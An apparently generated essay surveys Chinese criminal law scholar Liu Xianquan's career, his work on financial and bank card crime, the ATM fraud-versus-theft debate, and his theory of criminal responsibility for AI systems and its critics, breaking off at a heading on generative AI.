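# Liu Xianquan: the career and work of a Chinese criminal law scholar

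## Who is Liu Xianquan, and what posts has he held?

Liu Xianquan (刘宪权) is a professor of criminal law at East China University of Political Science and Law (ECUPL) in Shanghai. He worked on financial and internet crime before turning to artificial intelligence, the work through which readers outside China are most likely to come across him. In *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* (roughly, "Changes in criminal responsibility in the age of AI"), a Japanese translation, Liu (2021) argued that present-day AI systems are tools, so the people who build and use them are responsible for any crime. He added that if machines one day decide and act by a will of their own, the law on who can be guilty will have to change. Japanese journals print his name as 劉憲権, and in traditional Chinese characters it is 劉憲權.

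Most of the confirmed facts about Liu's career come from author notes in journals, a report of one guest lecture, and the preface to two talks he and a colleague gave in Japan. These sources leave long gaps, especially before 2012.

### The university and his career there

ECUPL is a university centred on law. It dates from 1952, and according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *East China University of Political Science and Law* (2023) it had more than 18,000 students, 1,300 academic staff and 19 schools on three Shanghai campuses. Criminal law is among its leading subjects. For much of its history it was a college (华东政法学院). It was still a college in May 1995, when the national degrees committee chose it as one of eight institutions to try out a professional master's degree in law, as Ren and Gao (2026) recall in *《华东政法大学法律专业学位教育三十年高质量发展白皮书》发布*, a news report on the degree's thirtieth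 anniversary. In 2026 ECUPL added special classes to that degree, including one on AI.

Liu's doctorate is his only confirmed degree. The author note to *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护* (2025), his article on protecting privacy through criminal law, lists him as a doctor of law but gives neither the university nor the year. His earlier degrees, the year he began teaching at ECUPL and the dates of his promotions are unconfirmed. He was a professor there by the spring of 2012, the earliest confirmed date, so most of these events must have happened well before then.

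On 7 April 2012, Liu spoke in Japan about the development of China's legislation on financial crime. His audience was a criminal law reading circle (刑法読書会) with its secretariat at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto. Yu Gaizhi spoke at the same meeting on the Chinese theory of crime, the general account of which elements make an act criminal. Yu was then at Shandong University and moved to ECUPL later that year.

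Matsumiya Takaaki, a professor at Ritsumeikan's graduate law school, introduced both talks when they appeared in Japanese as Matsumiya, Liu and Yu (2013), *日中比較刑事法セミナー(1)*. He wrote that they had led to an agreement between ECUPL and an economic criminal law research group (経済刑法研究会) in Kansai, the region around Osaka and Kyoto. The two sides agreed to cooperate on comparative research, particularly on securities crime. Matsumiya did not give the agreement's date or terms. He belonged to the Kansai group himself, so his remark that exchange with Shanghai scholars had become lively is an insider's judgment.

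The connection lasted, though. In 2021, nine years after the visit, Ritsumeikan's law review published Liu's article on AI and criminal responsibility, translated by Sun Wen, a researcher at ECUPL, under Matsumiya's supervision. Such visits were not unusual by then. The senior criminal law scholar Gao Mingxuan traced the growth of academic exchange between China and Japan to the 1980s in *在早稻田大学授予名誉博士学位仪式上的答谢辞* (2016), his speech on receiving an honorary doctorate from Waseda University in Tokyo.

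Liu was a dean at ECUPL by 2014. On 8 May that year, he gave a guest lecture on current issues in criminal law at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), and an English news report on the lecture called him dean of ECUPL's "faculty of law" (SUFE Law School, 2014). The report is a translation, and ECUPL has more than one school that teaches law, so it is unclear which one he headed. The dates of the deanship are also unconfirmed. His author notes from 2021 onwards give other titles, so the deanship is best treated as a past post.

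Both of his confirmed honours come from the same report. He received the title of National Model Worker, a state award open to people in every trade, and was named one of Shanghai's "Top Ten" model workers of 2013. The report's English is unclear here, but it seems that the city picked the ten from more than 5,000 earlier model workers and that Liu was the only one from education. Neither award is specifically for teaching, and it is unknown whether he has won a teaching prize.

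The 2021 translation lists him as a professor in ECUPL's criminal law school (刑事法学院). That affiliation may be a few years older than the publication, since several of the article's web references have 2018 access dates. It is unclear when he joined the school, what it was called before, and whether he ever held an office in it.

His present titles are clearer. The notes to the 2025 article on privacy and to *人工智能时代滥用技术优势交易行为的刑法规制* (2026), an article on traders who abuse a technological advantage, both list him as 功勋教授 (roughly "professor of merit") and as holder of a chair under the 经天学者 ("Jingtian Scholar") scheme. Neither note gives the year of appointment. The English version of the 2025 note lists him only as "Professor of Law School", which may be a loose translation or mean that he has moved from the criminal law school.

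The notes also indicate who has funded his research. The 2021 article came out of a project on the legal regulation of crime on information networks, backed by the National Social Science Fund, the main state funder for the field, and another on internet finance, commissioned by the China Law Society. The 2026 article belongs to a later major project of the Fund, on social governance and criminal law theory in the network age. The project numbers suggest that the three projects started in 2014, 2016 and 2020. The notes link the articles to grants but do not establish that Liu led the projects.

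### The law societies and advisory work

The China Law Society is the official national association of legal scholars and practitioners, and it has a research society for each main branch of law. The Shanghai Law Society is its local counterpart. A research society is partly a learned society and partly a channel to the state. For example, the research society for legislation met in Shanghai in November 2026 with more than 500 members, authors and guests, including academics and officials who draft laws, according to a report by the legal news site 法治网, *中国法学会立法学研究会第四次会员大会暨2026年学术年会在上海开幕* (2026). They heard the outgoing council's report and the results of the election for a new one, and held a study session on the latest plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The society also sends out policy papers meant to give lawmakers research they can refer to. Its president, Xu Anbiao,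 sits on the national legislature's committee on the constitution and laws.

An office in the criminal law societies would therefore be some evidence of Liu's influence as well as his standing among colleagues. It is unconfirmed whether he has held one, nationally or in Shanghai. His author notes of 2021, 2025 and 2026 list no such office, but this is weak evidence that he has held none, since notes this short seldom mention more than an academic post. His only confirmed tie to the China Law Society is the commissioned research project on internet finance, which does not amount to holding office.

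Liu also has no confirmed appointment as an adviser to a court, a procuratorate (the Chinese prosecuting authority) or a legislative body. He addresses legislators in print, and his 2026 article proposes a change to the criminal code, but any scholar can do that without being asked.

### The law he writes about

China has a single criminal code, the Criminal Law of 1997. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, revises it mainly through numbered amendments. These amend the text of the code itself, so an article's wording can change from one year to the next. The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate also issue binding judicial interpretations, separately or together, that specify how courts and prosecutors must apply an article.

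Article 182, on manipulating the securities and futures markets, shows how these fit together, and Liu's 2026 article traces its recent history. Article 182 lists several methods of manipulation, then adds a catch-all clause for "other methods". The 2015 version did not list spoofing, where a trader places a mass of orders and cancels them almost at once to give a false picture of demand. A Shanghai court still used the catch-all clause to convict the trading company Yishidun (伊世顿), in what Liu calls China's first criminal case involving high-frequency trading. A joint interpretation from the Supreme People's Court and Procuratorate, in force from 1 July 2019, then put spoofing under that clause nationwide. In 2020 the eleventh amendment to the code added spoofing to the list.

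In this instance, the courts acted before the legislature updated the code. That is convenient, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that only a written law can make an act a crime, which also forbids judges to punish by analogy. A common answer among Chinese scholars, which Liu has long defended, is to read catch-all clauses narrowly, so that they cover an unlisted act only if it is similar in nature to the listed ones and does comparable harm. He worries that otherwise judges in different places will decide similar cases differently.

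The Criminal Law does not cover much unlawful conduct. The Securities Law, as revised in 2019, forbids automated trading that endangers an exchange's systems or disrupts normal trading, and regulators can impose administrative penalties for it. Criminal punishment is for more serious cases. According to Liu, the criminal court assesses conduct that already breaks securities law a second time, to determine how badly it damaged the order of the market.

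That order is the legal interest (法益) behind Article 182, the good that the offence exists to protect. For theft, the legal interest is property. Lawyers use the idea to decide hard cases, since an act that does not affect the protected good should not count as the crime even if it seems to fit the wording.

Most offences require intent, and negligence is a crime only where the code provides for it. In his 2021 article, Liu adds that a charge of negligence requires both a breach of a duty of care and serious harm as a result. If a machine causes harm that its makers and users could not have foreseen, he treats it as an accident, for which nobody is criminally responsible.

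All of this presupposes a defendant with the capacity for criminal responsibility, which is the ability to understand and control one's conduct. Under the law, young children lack this capacity, as does anyone whose mental illness removed that understanding or control at the time of the act. Liu places self-determination and free will at the core of this capacity. But a subject of criminal liability, meaning someone or something the law can hold guilty, need not be human. The code also provides for crimes by "units" such as companies, and in the futures case the court found Yishidun itself guilty alongside three other defendants.

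## What did he work on before artificial intelligence?

Liu worked mostly on crimes involving money, and kept studying them as banking and payments moved online. His research on bank card crime is the best documented. He published on it with Zhang Honghong in 2005 and alone in 2008, and later had a National Social Science Fund grant to study it (11BFX107). *中国におけるクレジットカード犯罪に関する刑事立法の発展及び完備* (roughly, "The development and improvement of China's criminal legislation on credit card crime") appeared in 2013 in the same Japanese series as his 2012 talk.

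China's first criminal code, passed in 1979, had no offence specific to credit cards. When card fraud appeared in the 1980s, the authorities treated it as ordinary fraud, under a rule that allowed punishment by analogy with the closest existing article. The legislature created a separate offence of credit card fraud in June 1995. The 1997 code kept that offence and dropped the analogy rule.

In the 2013 paper, Liu called for a consistent definition of "credit card", liability for companies that commit card fraud, and better coverage of online card crime. He also wanted to remove "malicious overdraft" from card fraud and make it a separate offence. A person commits malicious overdraft by running up a debt on their own card, intending to keep the money, and not repaying when the bank asks. Liu argued that such people use a genuine card under their real name and deceive no one. The change would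 have affected most card fraud cases in Shanghai, where the courts took 178 in 2006 and 948 in 2010, over 90% of them overdrafts.

His research also moved to online subjects. The two grants behind his 2021 article were for work on information networks (14ZDB147) and internet finance (CLS2016ZDW48). In 2017 he published an article on internet property crime in *Peking University Law Journal* (中外法学, 2017, no. 4), which he later cited for his view of cash machines.

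He has continued to work in these fields since turning to AI. A second edition of his book on the principles of financial crime (金融犯罪刑法学原理) came out in 2020, and he returned to credit card crime in *ネット決済におけるクレジットカード犯罪の行為客体の新たな理解* (2022) (roughly, "A new understanding of the object of credit card crime in online payment"). The author note to that article adds "chief expert" after the number of the Fund's 2020 project, so he probably led that project.

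In the 2022 article, Liu reads "credit card" broadly. The legislature had ruled in 2004 that, in criminal law, the term covers any electronic payment card from a bank or other financial institution, including debit cards. Liu argues that it also covers virtual cards, which exist only as data. He says a person can commit fraud with a virtual card but cannot forge one, because forgery needs a physical object. He treats account details for services such as Alipay and WeChat Pay as an extension of card information, since the money in those accounts originally comes from a bank.

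I find the last step hard to reconcile with the 2004 definition, because the central bank classes payment companies as non-financial institutions. It also seems inconsistent with his narrow reading of catch-all clauses in securities law. He defends it by arguing that a legal term may cover something new if that reading stays within the public's ordinary understanding of the word.

The newspaper 法治日报 (2022) (*Legal Daily*) summarised an article on data crimes that he published in that year's fifth issue of China's criminal law journal (中国刑事法杂志). He argued that these crimes harm the state's order of data management, a legal interest independent of the traditional ones. An act could therefore be a data crime without harming anyone's property or privacy. For general data, he would criminalise illegally obtaining, transmitting or analysing it, but not illegally storing or using it.

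### The Xu Ting case

Liu's writing on AI developed most directly from his work on an older dispute over whether tricking a cash machine is fraud or theft. The best-known case is that of Xu Ting, who found a faulty machine in Guangzhou that took 1 yuan from his account for every 1,000 it paid out. According to Finextra's *Re-trial for ATM 'thief' given life sentence*, he withdrew nearly 175,000 yuan in 171 transactions. Liu's 2021 article says Xu had just over 170 yuan in his account and withdrew over 170,000. The two accounts are consistent, since at that rate the machine would have taken about 175 yuan from his account for 175,000 yuan in withdrawals, roughly his whole balance.

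Liu dates the withdrawals to 2006, while Finextra, relying on local press reports, dates them to May 2005. Liu's year is the better one to use. Some Chinese articles call the case a 2007 case because it came to court and became famous that year.

The court convicted Xu of theft and sentenced him to life in prison. This was the minimum under the code's special clause at the time for stealing an "especially huge" amount from a financial institution, as Fu Liqing (2008) pointed out in *Analysis on the legal nature of malicious withdrawal from a defected ATM*. The only other penalty was death. After a public outcry, a retrial in 2008 cut the sentence to five years.

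Article 63 of the code allows a sentence below the legal minimum in special circumstances. *关于许霆案的刑法分析* (roughly, "A criminal law analysis of the Xu Ting case"), an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, defended applying it to Xu, arguing that the bank's own fault had created a huge temptation and so he was less to blame than an ordinary thief. Bai Bin (2009), in *刑法的困境与宪法的解答*, went further and argued that the special clause violated the constitutional guarantee of equality. Bai also noted that *Peking University Law Journal* had just given more than 100 pages to professors' comments on the case, and that the professors were far from agreeing.

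### Can a machine be deceived?

In Chinese doctrine, fraud requires the offender to deceive someone, who forms a mistaken belief and hands over property because of it. In theft, the offender takes property against the holder's will. So if a machine cannot hold a mistaken belief, nobody can defraud it, and taking its cash must be either theft or no crime.

The relevant cases are those in which someone finds another person's card, knows the PIN and withdraws money, and those in which a cardholder like Xu exploits a fault in the machine. The sentence could depend heavily on whether the crime was classed as fraud or theft. The criminal law scholar Liu Mingxiang gave the example of a man who withdraws 100,000 yuan with a found card. He would face five to ten years in prison for card fraud if he did this at a bank counter, but life imprisonment or the death penalty if he used a cash machine and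 it counted as theft from a financial institution.

Zhang Mingkai, a professor at Tsinghua University, thinks that both kinds are theft. Zhang (2009), in *非法使用信用卡在ATM机取款的行为构成盗窃罪* (roughly, "Illegally using a credit card to withdraw cash from an ATM is theft"), argues from the wording of the code. The article on card fraud is in a section headed "financial fraud" and uses the same word for fraud as the general article. He concludes that the word should mean the same in both places, so card fraud, like ordinary fraud, requires deceiving a person. On the unequal sentences, he replied that courts could use Article 63, and that a reading is not correct just because it favours the defendant.

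Liu Mingxiang thinks that both kinds are card fraud. In the passages that Zhang quotes, he concedes that machines cannot be deceived, but argues that the people behind a cash machine can be, since it acts on their will. He likens the machine's legal position to that of an "electronic clerk". Liu Xianquan oversimplifies this argument when he cites Liu Mingxiang for the view that a cash machine should count as a person. Liu Mingxiang also argues that card fraud is a special offence that need not share every feature of ordinary fraud.

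Zhang argued at length against the idea of the "electronic clerk". If handing over goods is enough to make a machine a victim of fraud, then a vending machine that accepts an iron disc is a victim, and so is a robot housekeeper that someone hacks into giving away the silver. And if a cash machine counts as a person, smashing one open to take the money should be robbery, because the thief has used violence on it, but no one accepts that conclusion.

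### Liu's "robot"

Liu Xianquan classifies a cash machine as a "robot" (机器人, in Chinese literally "machine person"), rather than as a machine or a person. Unlike an ordinary machine, which just runs, a cash machine compares the PIN a customer enters with the one on file and pays only if they match. Liu calls this recognition and says it is a function of the human brain that programmers have given the device. It is the only such function the device has. He put the "human" share of such robots at 10–30%, without explaining how he measured it. He developed his three stages of AI from this scale.

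He then divides the cases by which part of the robot the offender exploits. A proper withdrawal needs a genuine card, the right PIN and a lawful holder, but the machine will pay out without the third. Someone who uses a found card exploits that gap. Liu says this causes an error in the machine's recognition, just as it would with a clerk, so it is fraud. Xu met all three conditions, so the machine made no such error. He only took advantage of a breakdown. Liu compares this to taking money from a person with a mental illness, which is theft.

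This matches how the authorities treated both kinds of case. In May 2008 the Supreme People's Procuratorate stated that using a found card at a cash machine is credit card fraud, and the court had convicted Xu of theft. Zhang's view conflicts with the procuratorate's position, and Liu Mingxiang's conflicts with Xu's conviction.

It also covers a case that troubled Liu Mingxiang. Some banks issued passbooks, which are not credit cards, that worked in cash machines. Liu Mingxiang held that ordinary fraud needs a human victim, so he could not call using a found passbook in a cash machine fraud. Liu Xianquan can, because he thinks the machine can be deceived. Qu Xuewu (2008), in *数字时代诈骗犯罪认定探微* (roughly, "On identifying fraud in the digital age"), also argued that digital terminals can be targets of fraud.

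Zhang argues that a cash machine cannot be in error because it has no beliefs. It pays if the steps and the PIN are right, and refuses even the true owner if they are wrong. Liu's own description supports this. He says the machine checks the card and the PIN, not whether the customer is the lawful holder, and with a found card both are genuine. A clerk who sees the same card and PIN may well wrongly assume that the customer owns the card, but the machine makes no such assumption. Liu's argument works better for a forged card, which the machine accepts as genuine when it is not.

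The comparison with mental illness also creates a problem for his argument. Taking money from someone with a severe mental illness is theft because that person cannot understand what is happening. Zhang makes the same point about a three-year-old who swaps her necklace for a bag of sweets, which is still theft even though she hands it over. Even a working cash machine understands less than the child does. If lack of understanding makes the crime theft rather than fraud, every such withdrawal should be theft, as Zhang argues.

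Liu also argues that the will a programmed machine expresses is really the will of the humans who programmed it. This is more plausible, but it makes the robot unnecessary, because the deceived party is then the bank. Nie Jingbo (2010), a lecturer at Xichang College, also looked to the humans behind the machine in *对"机器是不可以被骗的"的批判* (roughly, "A critique of 'machines cannot be deceived'"), and called the whole debate about machines meaningless. Nie asks what bank staff would have done had they been present. They would have paid someone with the right card and PIN, so the user of a found card deceives them. They would never have let Xu withdraw more than he had, so he took the money against their will. Nie reaches the same results as Liu without giving the machine a mind, but his argument relies on a fiction, since nobody at the bank held any belief about either customer at the time.

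It is also hard to say which devices the argument should cover. Nie points out that an electronic locker recognises its card, a combination case its code and, in a sense, a door lock its key. If recognition is enough, a burglar who opens a door with a skeleton key has committed fraud. Liu can reply that only a programmed device counts, and that a cash machine pays out money whereas a lock only opens. The first reply does not exclude the electronic locker. The second is better, though Zhang would say that the customer takes the notes from the slot much as a thief takes a bag from a locker.

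I don't think Liu needs the robot argument in Xu's case. Xu didn't lie or use a false card or name, so the first element of fraud is missing whether or not a machine can be deceived. Liu gave the same reason in 2013 for separating malicious overdrafts from card fraud.

He still makes this argument in *人工智能迭代发展对财产犯罪刑事责任的影响* (2026), an article on AI and property crime reposted that August, and denies that he is playing with words. He says cash machines are not people, because they do not read newspapers or fall in love, but they do a job that clerks used to do. He now includes fingerprint and face recognition among their checks. This helps his case, because a machine that accepts a false face has misidentified someone, but it does not settle whether a wrong output is a mistaken belief.

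Other legal systems avoided the question by legislating. Germany and Japan have computer fraud offences that do not require a person to be deceived. Taiwan added three in 1997, including one covering machines that pay out money (Hsu Heng-da, *電腦詐欺與不正方法*, 2015). Liu Mingxiang wanted mainland China to do the same. Zhang thought this unnecessary because Chinese theft law could be read to cover intangible property such as a bank balance. Liu Xianquan's view also leaves less need for a new offence, since ordinary fraud would already cover the deception of any machine capable of recognition.

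## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence in 2017 and 2018?

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for a "new generation" of AI. The plan made AI a national strategy and called for laws, ethical rules and a way to assess and supervise the technology's safety. Papers on AI and criminal law then multiplied. Liu Yanhong (2019), a professor at Southeast University, suggested in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (roughly, "A critique of anti-intellectualism in legal research on AI") that the plan may have set off the surge. Liu Renwen (2020) more firmly described the surge as a response to the plan in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* (roughly, "Criminal risks from intelligent agents and who is responsible for them").

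Liu Xianquan published articles on AI in the first 2018 issues of three journals. He and Hu Hejia wrote the one in 法学, which is about whether intelligent robots can have the capacity for criminal responsibility. The other two, in 东方法学 and 法商研究, are about the dangers of AI and how criminal law should respond. These are his earliest confirmed articles on AI itself. Given how long journals take to publish, he probably wrote them in the second half of 2017.

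Liu's most disputed claim was already in his article with Hu. They argued that a robot might develop a will of its own through deep learning, the training of layered neural networks on large amounts of data. If the robot then did serious harm outside its programming, they argued, it should bear criminal responsibility itself. Ye Liangfang (2019), a professor at Zhejiang University, quotes the claim in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (roughly, "Is AI a fit subject of criminal liability?").

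Liu set out his full scheme in an essay in the first 2019 issue of 法学. Ritsumeikan's law review translated the essay in 2021. He consulted most of its web sources in June 2018 and the last on 4 December, so he finished it just before publication. In an afterword to the translation, Matsumiya says that Liu spoke on the same subject at a joint research meeting in 2019. Matsumiya also says that Liu took his doctorate at Erasmus University in the Netherlands. Liu's author notes don't include this.

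### Why he took it up

In the 2021 article, Liu gives no personal reason for changing subject. He opens with the State Council's plan and Xi Jinping's October 2018 remark on the strategic importance of AI, so he clearly knew that the topic had official backing. He then gives two reasons why criminal lawyers should study machines that do not exist yet.

Liu argues that technology moves quickly and criminal legislation slowly, so if lawmakers wait until machines have wills of their own, people may no longer be able to control them. He sides with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI might destroy humanity, over Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, who said in May 2018 that it could not threaten human safety. Liu argues that executives are poor judges of the danger because they want to develop AI without restrictions. He admits that some scientists also disagree with Hawking,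 but he would rather believe in the danger and be wrong, because the only harm would be some needless worry.

Hawking's fame as a physicist is thin support for a forecast about AI, and critics soon disputed that preparing for it costs nothing.

His earlier work probably also led him to AI, though this is an inference. The 2017 article behind his view of cash machines appeared in the fourth of its journal's six issues that year, so he had probably drafted it before the State Council published its plan. Many of his examples of AI crime also come from his earlier fields. These examples include high-speed securities trading, stolen account details, and lending platforms that search the internet for a debtor's friends and relatives. The plan may have made AI a more attractive label, but he had already been working on many of the subjects he applied it to.

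### Yesterday, today and tomorrow

Liu divides the history of robots into three stages, which he calls yesterday, today and tomorrow.

| Stage | Example | Can it learn? | Has it a will of its own? | "Human" share | Who is responsible for a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot | Cash machine, factory arm | No | No | 10–30% | The user |
| Weak AI | Self-driving car, Go program | Yes | No | 50–70% | The developer, the user or both |
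| Strong AI | None yet | Yes | Yes | 90% or more | The machine, sometimes with its developer or user |

Liu believes that as a machine gains control over what it does, the people behind it lose control. Since he considers self-determination the core of the capacity for criminal responsibility, he concludes that responsibility must move to whoever now has self-determination.

The only evidence Liu gives for the middle percentages is an August 2017 contest between hospital doctors and an image-analysis system from two Chinese universities. The system was slightly more accurate than the doctors at spotting rectal cancer on scans, and much faster. But the contest measured skill, and a program could outperform every doctor and still be weak AI by Liu's definition, because it would have no will of its own. The percentages therefore can't be used to tell when a machine has become strong AI. Liu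 says that gradual change will at some point become a change in kind, but he gives no test that a court could use to recognise it.

In Liu's account, responsibility shifts less directly than the trade-off suggests, moving towards the developer first and reaching the machine only at the last stage. He compares the maker of an ordinary robot to the maker of a kitchen knife, who is not to blame for a stabbing. With weak AI, he wants developers and users to bear heavier responsibility than people who commit crimes with ordinary robots, because the machine's "human" part comes mainly from the developer's programming.

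### Who is responsible for weak AI?

Liu thinks existing law can deal with most crimes involving weak AI. For example, stealing personal data is a crime whatever software the thief uses. He also discusses an amateur Go tournament in April 2018, where an unknown player allegedly won with the help of a Go program. He says this was fraud if the prize was large, and otherwise only bad sportsmanship.

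His rules for dividing responsibility start with the developer's purpose. A developer who deliberately builds a machine useful only for crime commits an intentional offence, and so does a user who knows what it is for. A user who mistakes it for a lawful product is guilty of negligence at most, and only if they had a duty to foresee the harm. If the developer and user planned the crime together, the usual rules on joint crime apply.

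If a user misuses a machine that has a lawful purpose, the user is responsible for an intentional or negligent offence, depending on their state of mind. If the developer carelessly left a defect in the program, a user who knowingly exploits it is guilty of an intentional crime, while the developer is guilty of negligence. If the user was merely careless, both are negligent. Liu says the knowing user may be an "indirect perpetrator", meaning someone who commits a crime through another person. This is hard to reconcile with his view that weak AI is a tool, since people who use tools commit their crimes directly.

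The exception is unforeseeable harm, which Liu treats as an accident, including harm that comes from the limits of the technology.

In negligence cases, Liu would hold designers to a high professional standard of care, because the technology is risky and only specialists understand it. He would expect only everyday care from ordinary users, though users in fields such as medicine or aerospace may also have professional duties.

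### The self-driving car

Liu applies these rules to a fully self-driving car that breaks a traffic rule and causes a fatal crash. The traditional traffic offence applies to people engaged in transport, normally the driver, but this car has only passengers. A passenger who does not interfere with the car has done nothing to cause the crash, so Liu says they bear no responsibility. The car was following its program, and he traces even a malfunction back to a mistake in the design, so the designer can be guilty of negligence.

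An important condition is that the law must first give designers a duty to make sure their cars obey traffic rules. When Liu wrote, China had only some local documents and the trial rules for road tests that three ministries had issued in April 2018. He asked lawmakers to settle the harder cases in which a car still has a driver, including crashes after the system prompts the driver to take over.

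His reasoning about malfunctions is too hasty. If every fault in the program results from a designer's mistake, his rule that unforeseeable harm is an accident applies to almost no cases. A car that learns from data may also fail in a situation its designers had no reason to test, even if no one wrote faulty code. A court would still have to ask what a careful designer would have done.

### Punishing strong AI

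In arguing that strong AI should be held criminally responsible, Liu starts from the claim that it would have the two abilities responsibility requires, understanding and control. He reasons that it could perceive the facts through electronic eyes and ears, judge them by the moral and legal rules in its program, and decide for itself whether to act.

He also compares strong AI with a company, which Chinese law can already convict. A company exists only through its members, whereas a strong AI would be an individual with its own will. He argues that if the law can punish a company, there is no reason to exclude something more like a human being.

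Some scholars had objected that none of China's punishments would work on a machine, which has no life, freedom or property to lose. Liu replied that legislators first decide what is a crime and then find a punishment for it. The criminal code of 1979 left out companies partly because its main punishments did not suit them. Legislators later solved this by having courts fine the company and punish the people responsible.

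He proposes new punishments for machines on the same principle. If a strong AI has no body, a court could delete the data the AI needed for the crime, which he compares to cutting off a murderer's hands. The court could also rewrite the program to bring it back under human control, or delete it entirely, the equivalent of execution. For a robot with a body, he suggests restricting its movements or confining it while people re-educate it by entering ethical and legal rules. If that failed, they could destroy it. Fines would become possible if the law ever let robots own property.

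Matsumiya has written on the same question, and in his afterword he compared his position with those of Liu and the Taiwanese scholar Chang Li-ching. He thought Liu was the most willing to hold AI responsible and Chang the least, with himself in between.

### Is it a real question?

Liu Yanhong thought much of this research was a waste of time. She complained that lawyers were inventing problems, attaching "AI" to old topics and chasing citations. One of her examples was cash machines. China has had them since 1987, and lawyers had long debated, without reference to AI, whether a machine can be deceived.

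She does not name Liu Xianquan, and the criticism about cash machines is only partly fair to him. He says explicitly that these machines cannot learn and belong to the stage before AI. But he calls that stage the "yesterday" of AI, which is how an old argument about bank cards came to be included in an essay on AI.

Liu Yanhong's criticism of the robot Sophia applies more directly to Liu Xianquan. Saudi Arabia gave Sophia citizenship in October 2017, and he cites this as a precedent for treating robots somewhat like people, although he concedes that Sophia has no will of its own. She calls the grant of citizenship a publicity stunt and notes that Saudi women had limited rights.

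She also mocks the idea that it is better to believe in strong AI just in case, a proverb Liu Xianquan uses too. By that logic, she says, lawyers should be drafting rules for aliens. She adds that if strong AI were more intelligent than people, it would hardly accept the laws they had written for it. This is a good objection to Liu's punishments, because they all require people to control strong AI, which he fears they may be unable to do.

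Liu Renwen thinks she went too far, and points to deaths involving factory robots and self-driving cars as evidence that the risks are real. Those cases show that weak AI is dangerous, but not that strong AI is coming. Her label has lasted. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (roughly, "How law journals should respond to digital law"), writes that research on law and digital technology still often faces the charge of being "anti-intellectual".

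It is unconfirmed whether Liu Xianquan ever answered her directly. In the fifth 2019 issue of 法学评论, he published a reply to scholars who deny that strong AI can be criminally responsible. Her article came out in the fifth issue of another journal that year, so he was unlikely to be replying to it.

### Can a machine have a will?

Ye names Liu and challenges his starting point. Ye noticed that the two sides were often discussing different machines. Liu's opponents would point out that current AI is only a tool, which Liu accepts, but leave open what future AI might be. Ye argues that no machine will ever be fit to bear criminal liability.

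His first argument is that machines lack common sense and can copy existing knowledge but cannot discover anything new. Advances in AI have since made much of this argument outdated.

Liu thinks that scientists will not make a machine conscious by copying the brain, letting a machine learn as a child does, or connecting brains to computers. He argues that consciousness develops as a person grows up among other people, and a machine has no childhood. Even if scientists explained how the brain produces consciousness, he doubts that they could put it into something that is not alive. These are good reasons to think that building a conscious machine would be very difficult, but they do not prove it impossible. He also argues that a driverless car has no will because it never moves until a person starts it. But people do not bring themselves into existence either, so needing someone else to start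 it does not show that the car has no will.

Liu offers little evidence on the other side. He cites the films *A.I.* and *I, Robot* and an MIT experiment called Norman, in which researchers trained a system on descriptions of death, though he admits that the system had no will.

Feng Jie, a lecturer at Tianjin University of Commerce, argues in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (2019; roughly, "Can AI be a legal subject? A reflection from legal theory") that robots cannot hold rights or duties because they do not understand a rule as a rule. Feng compares them to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can learn that taking another's banana leads to punishment, but does not understand that it *ought* not to take it. In Feng's view, a robot adjusts to consequences in the same way. A footnote names Liu and rejects his view. But Feng uses "strong AI" for systems that learn rules from data, including many that Liu would call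 weak. The two largely agree that the ones Liu would call weak are not responsible.

A machine might also escape human control without being conscious. Liu's categories don't clearly cover such a machine, because he defines strong AI by its own consciousness and will, and assumes that weak AI stays within the limits people have programmed.

### Companies and punishment

Feng, Ye and Liu Renwen all point out a weakness in the comparison with companies. People make a company's decisions, and the law treats what those people do as the company's act, but a strong AI that decides for itself has no such people behind it. Ye adds that a fine on a company costs its shareholders money, which gives them a reason to run it better.

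In a passage of his 2019 reply that Liu Renwen quotes, Liu Xianquan wrote that the biggest difference between a person and an intelligent robot is that the person is alive. He argued that companies are not alive either, so life cannot be a condition of criminal responsibility. This answers the objection about life but not the one about human decisions.

The critics' best argument is about punishment. Liu Yanhong points out that repair shops delete data and replace programs every day, and nobody thinks they are punishing the device. Ye argues that punishment deters people because they fear pain and loss, which machines do not. Liu Xianquan could reply that something with a will of its own might want to go on existing. But he treats robots with feelings as a further development and says human punishments might suit them once they exist, so the strong AI he wants to punish now need not feel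 anything.

Liu Renwen proposes a simpler solution. If a machine has seriously harmed people and is likely to do so again, a court could take technical advice and order someone to remove the danger, without having to find the machine guilty. This would allow the same deletions as Liu Xianquan's scheme, so it is unclear what a criminal conviction would add.

### Judging the developers instead

Yu Chong (2019), an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the debate about robot defendants distracts from the people who build the systems. In *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* (roughly, "How criminal law should assess AI, from the standpoint of criminal compliance"), he cites two of Liu's 2018 articles as examples of the view he opposes. He wants criminal law to examine how developers choose data, design algorithms and use them.

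His method is the compliance programme, a company's internal system for preventing crimes. An AI company would have to assess the risks of its products, appoint independent compliance staff, make senior managers responsible and make its algorithms explainable. A company that knew of unlawful conduct and failed to prevent avoidable harm could be guilty of a crime by omission. One that had carried out a proper programme could receive a lighter sentence or escape liability.

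Yu's approach is closer to Liu's than Yu suggests. Liu also holds developers responsible for weak AI, and wants the state to set standards for their work. Liu Yanhong and Ye both think the useful question is how new technology changes people's duties of care. Yu mainly adds a way to work out what those duties are, which Liu mostly leaves to future legislation. Yu accepts that a compliance programme cannot cover what nobody can explain or control, so some harm would still go unpunished, as it does under Liu's rule on accidents.

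## What has he argued since generative AI arrived?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Liu had an existing product to compare with his theory. His earliest confirmed article on generative AI is *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (roughly, "The development of generative AI and the emergence of capacity for criminal responsibility"), published in the second issue of 2024 of 法学论坛, a journal of the Shandong Law Society. The journal's record lists Liu as the only author.

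He classes ChatGPT as weak AI, so under his three-stage scheme people are still responsible for what it does. But he also thinks generative AI may change who can be guilty of a crime, not just how people commit crimes.

### Could a system like ChatGPT be guilty?

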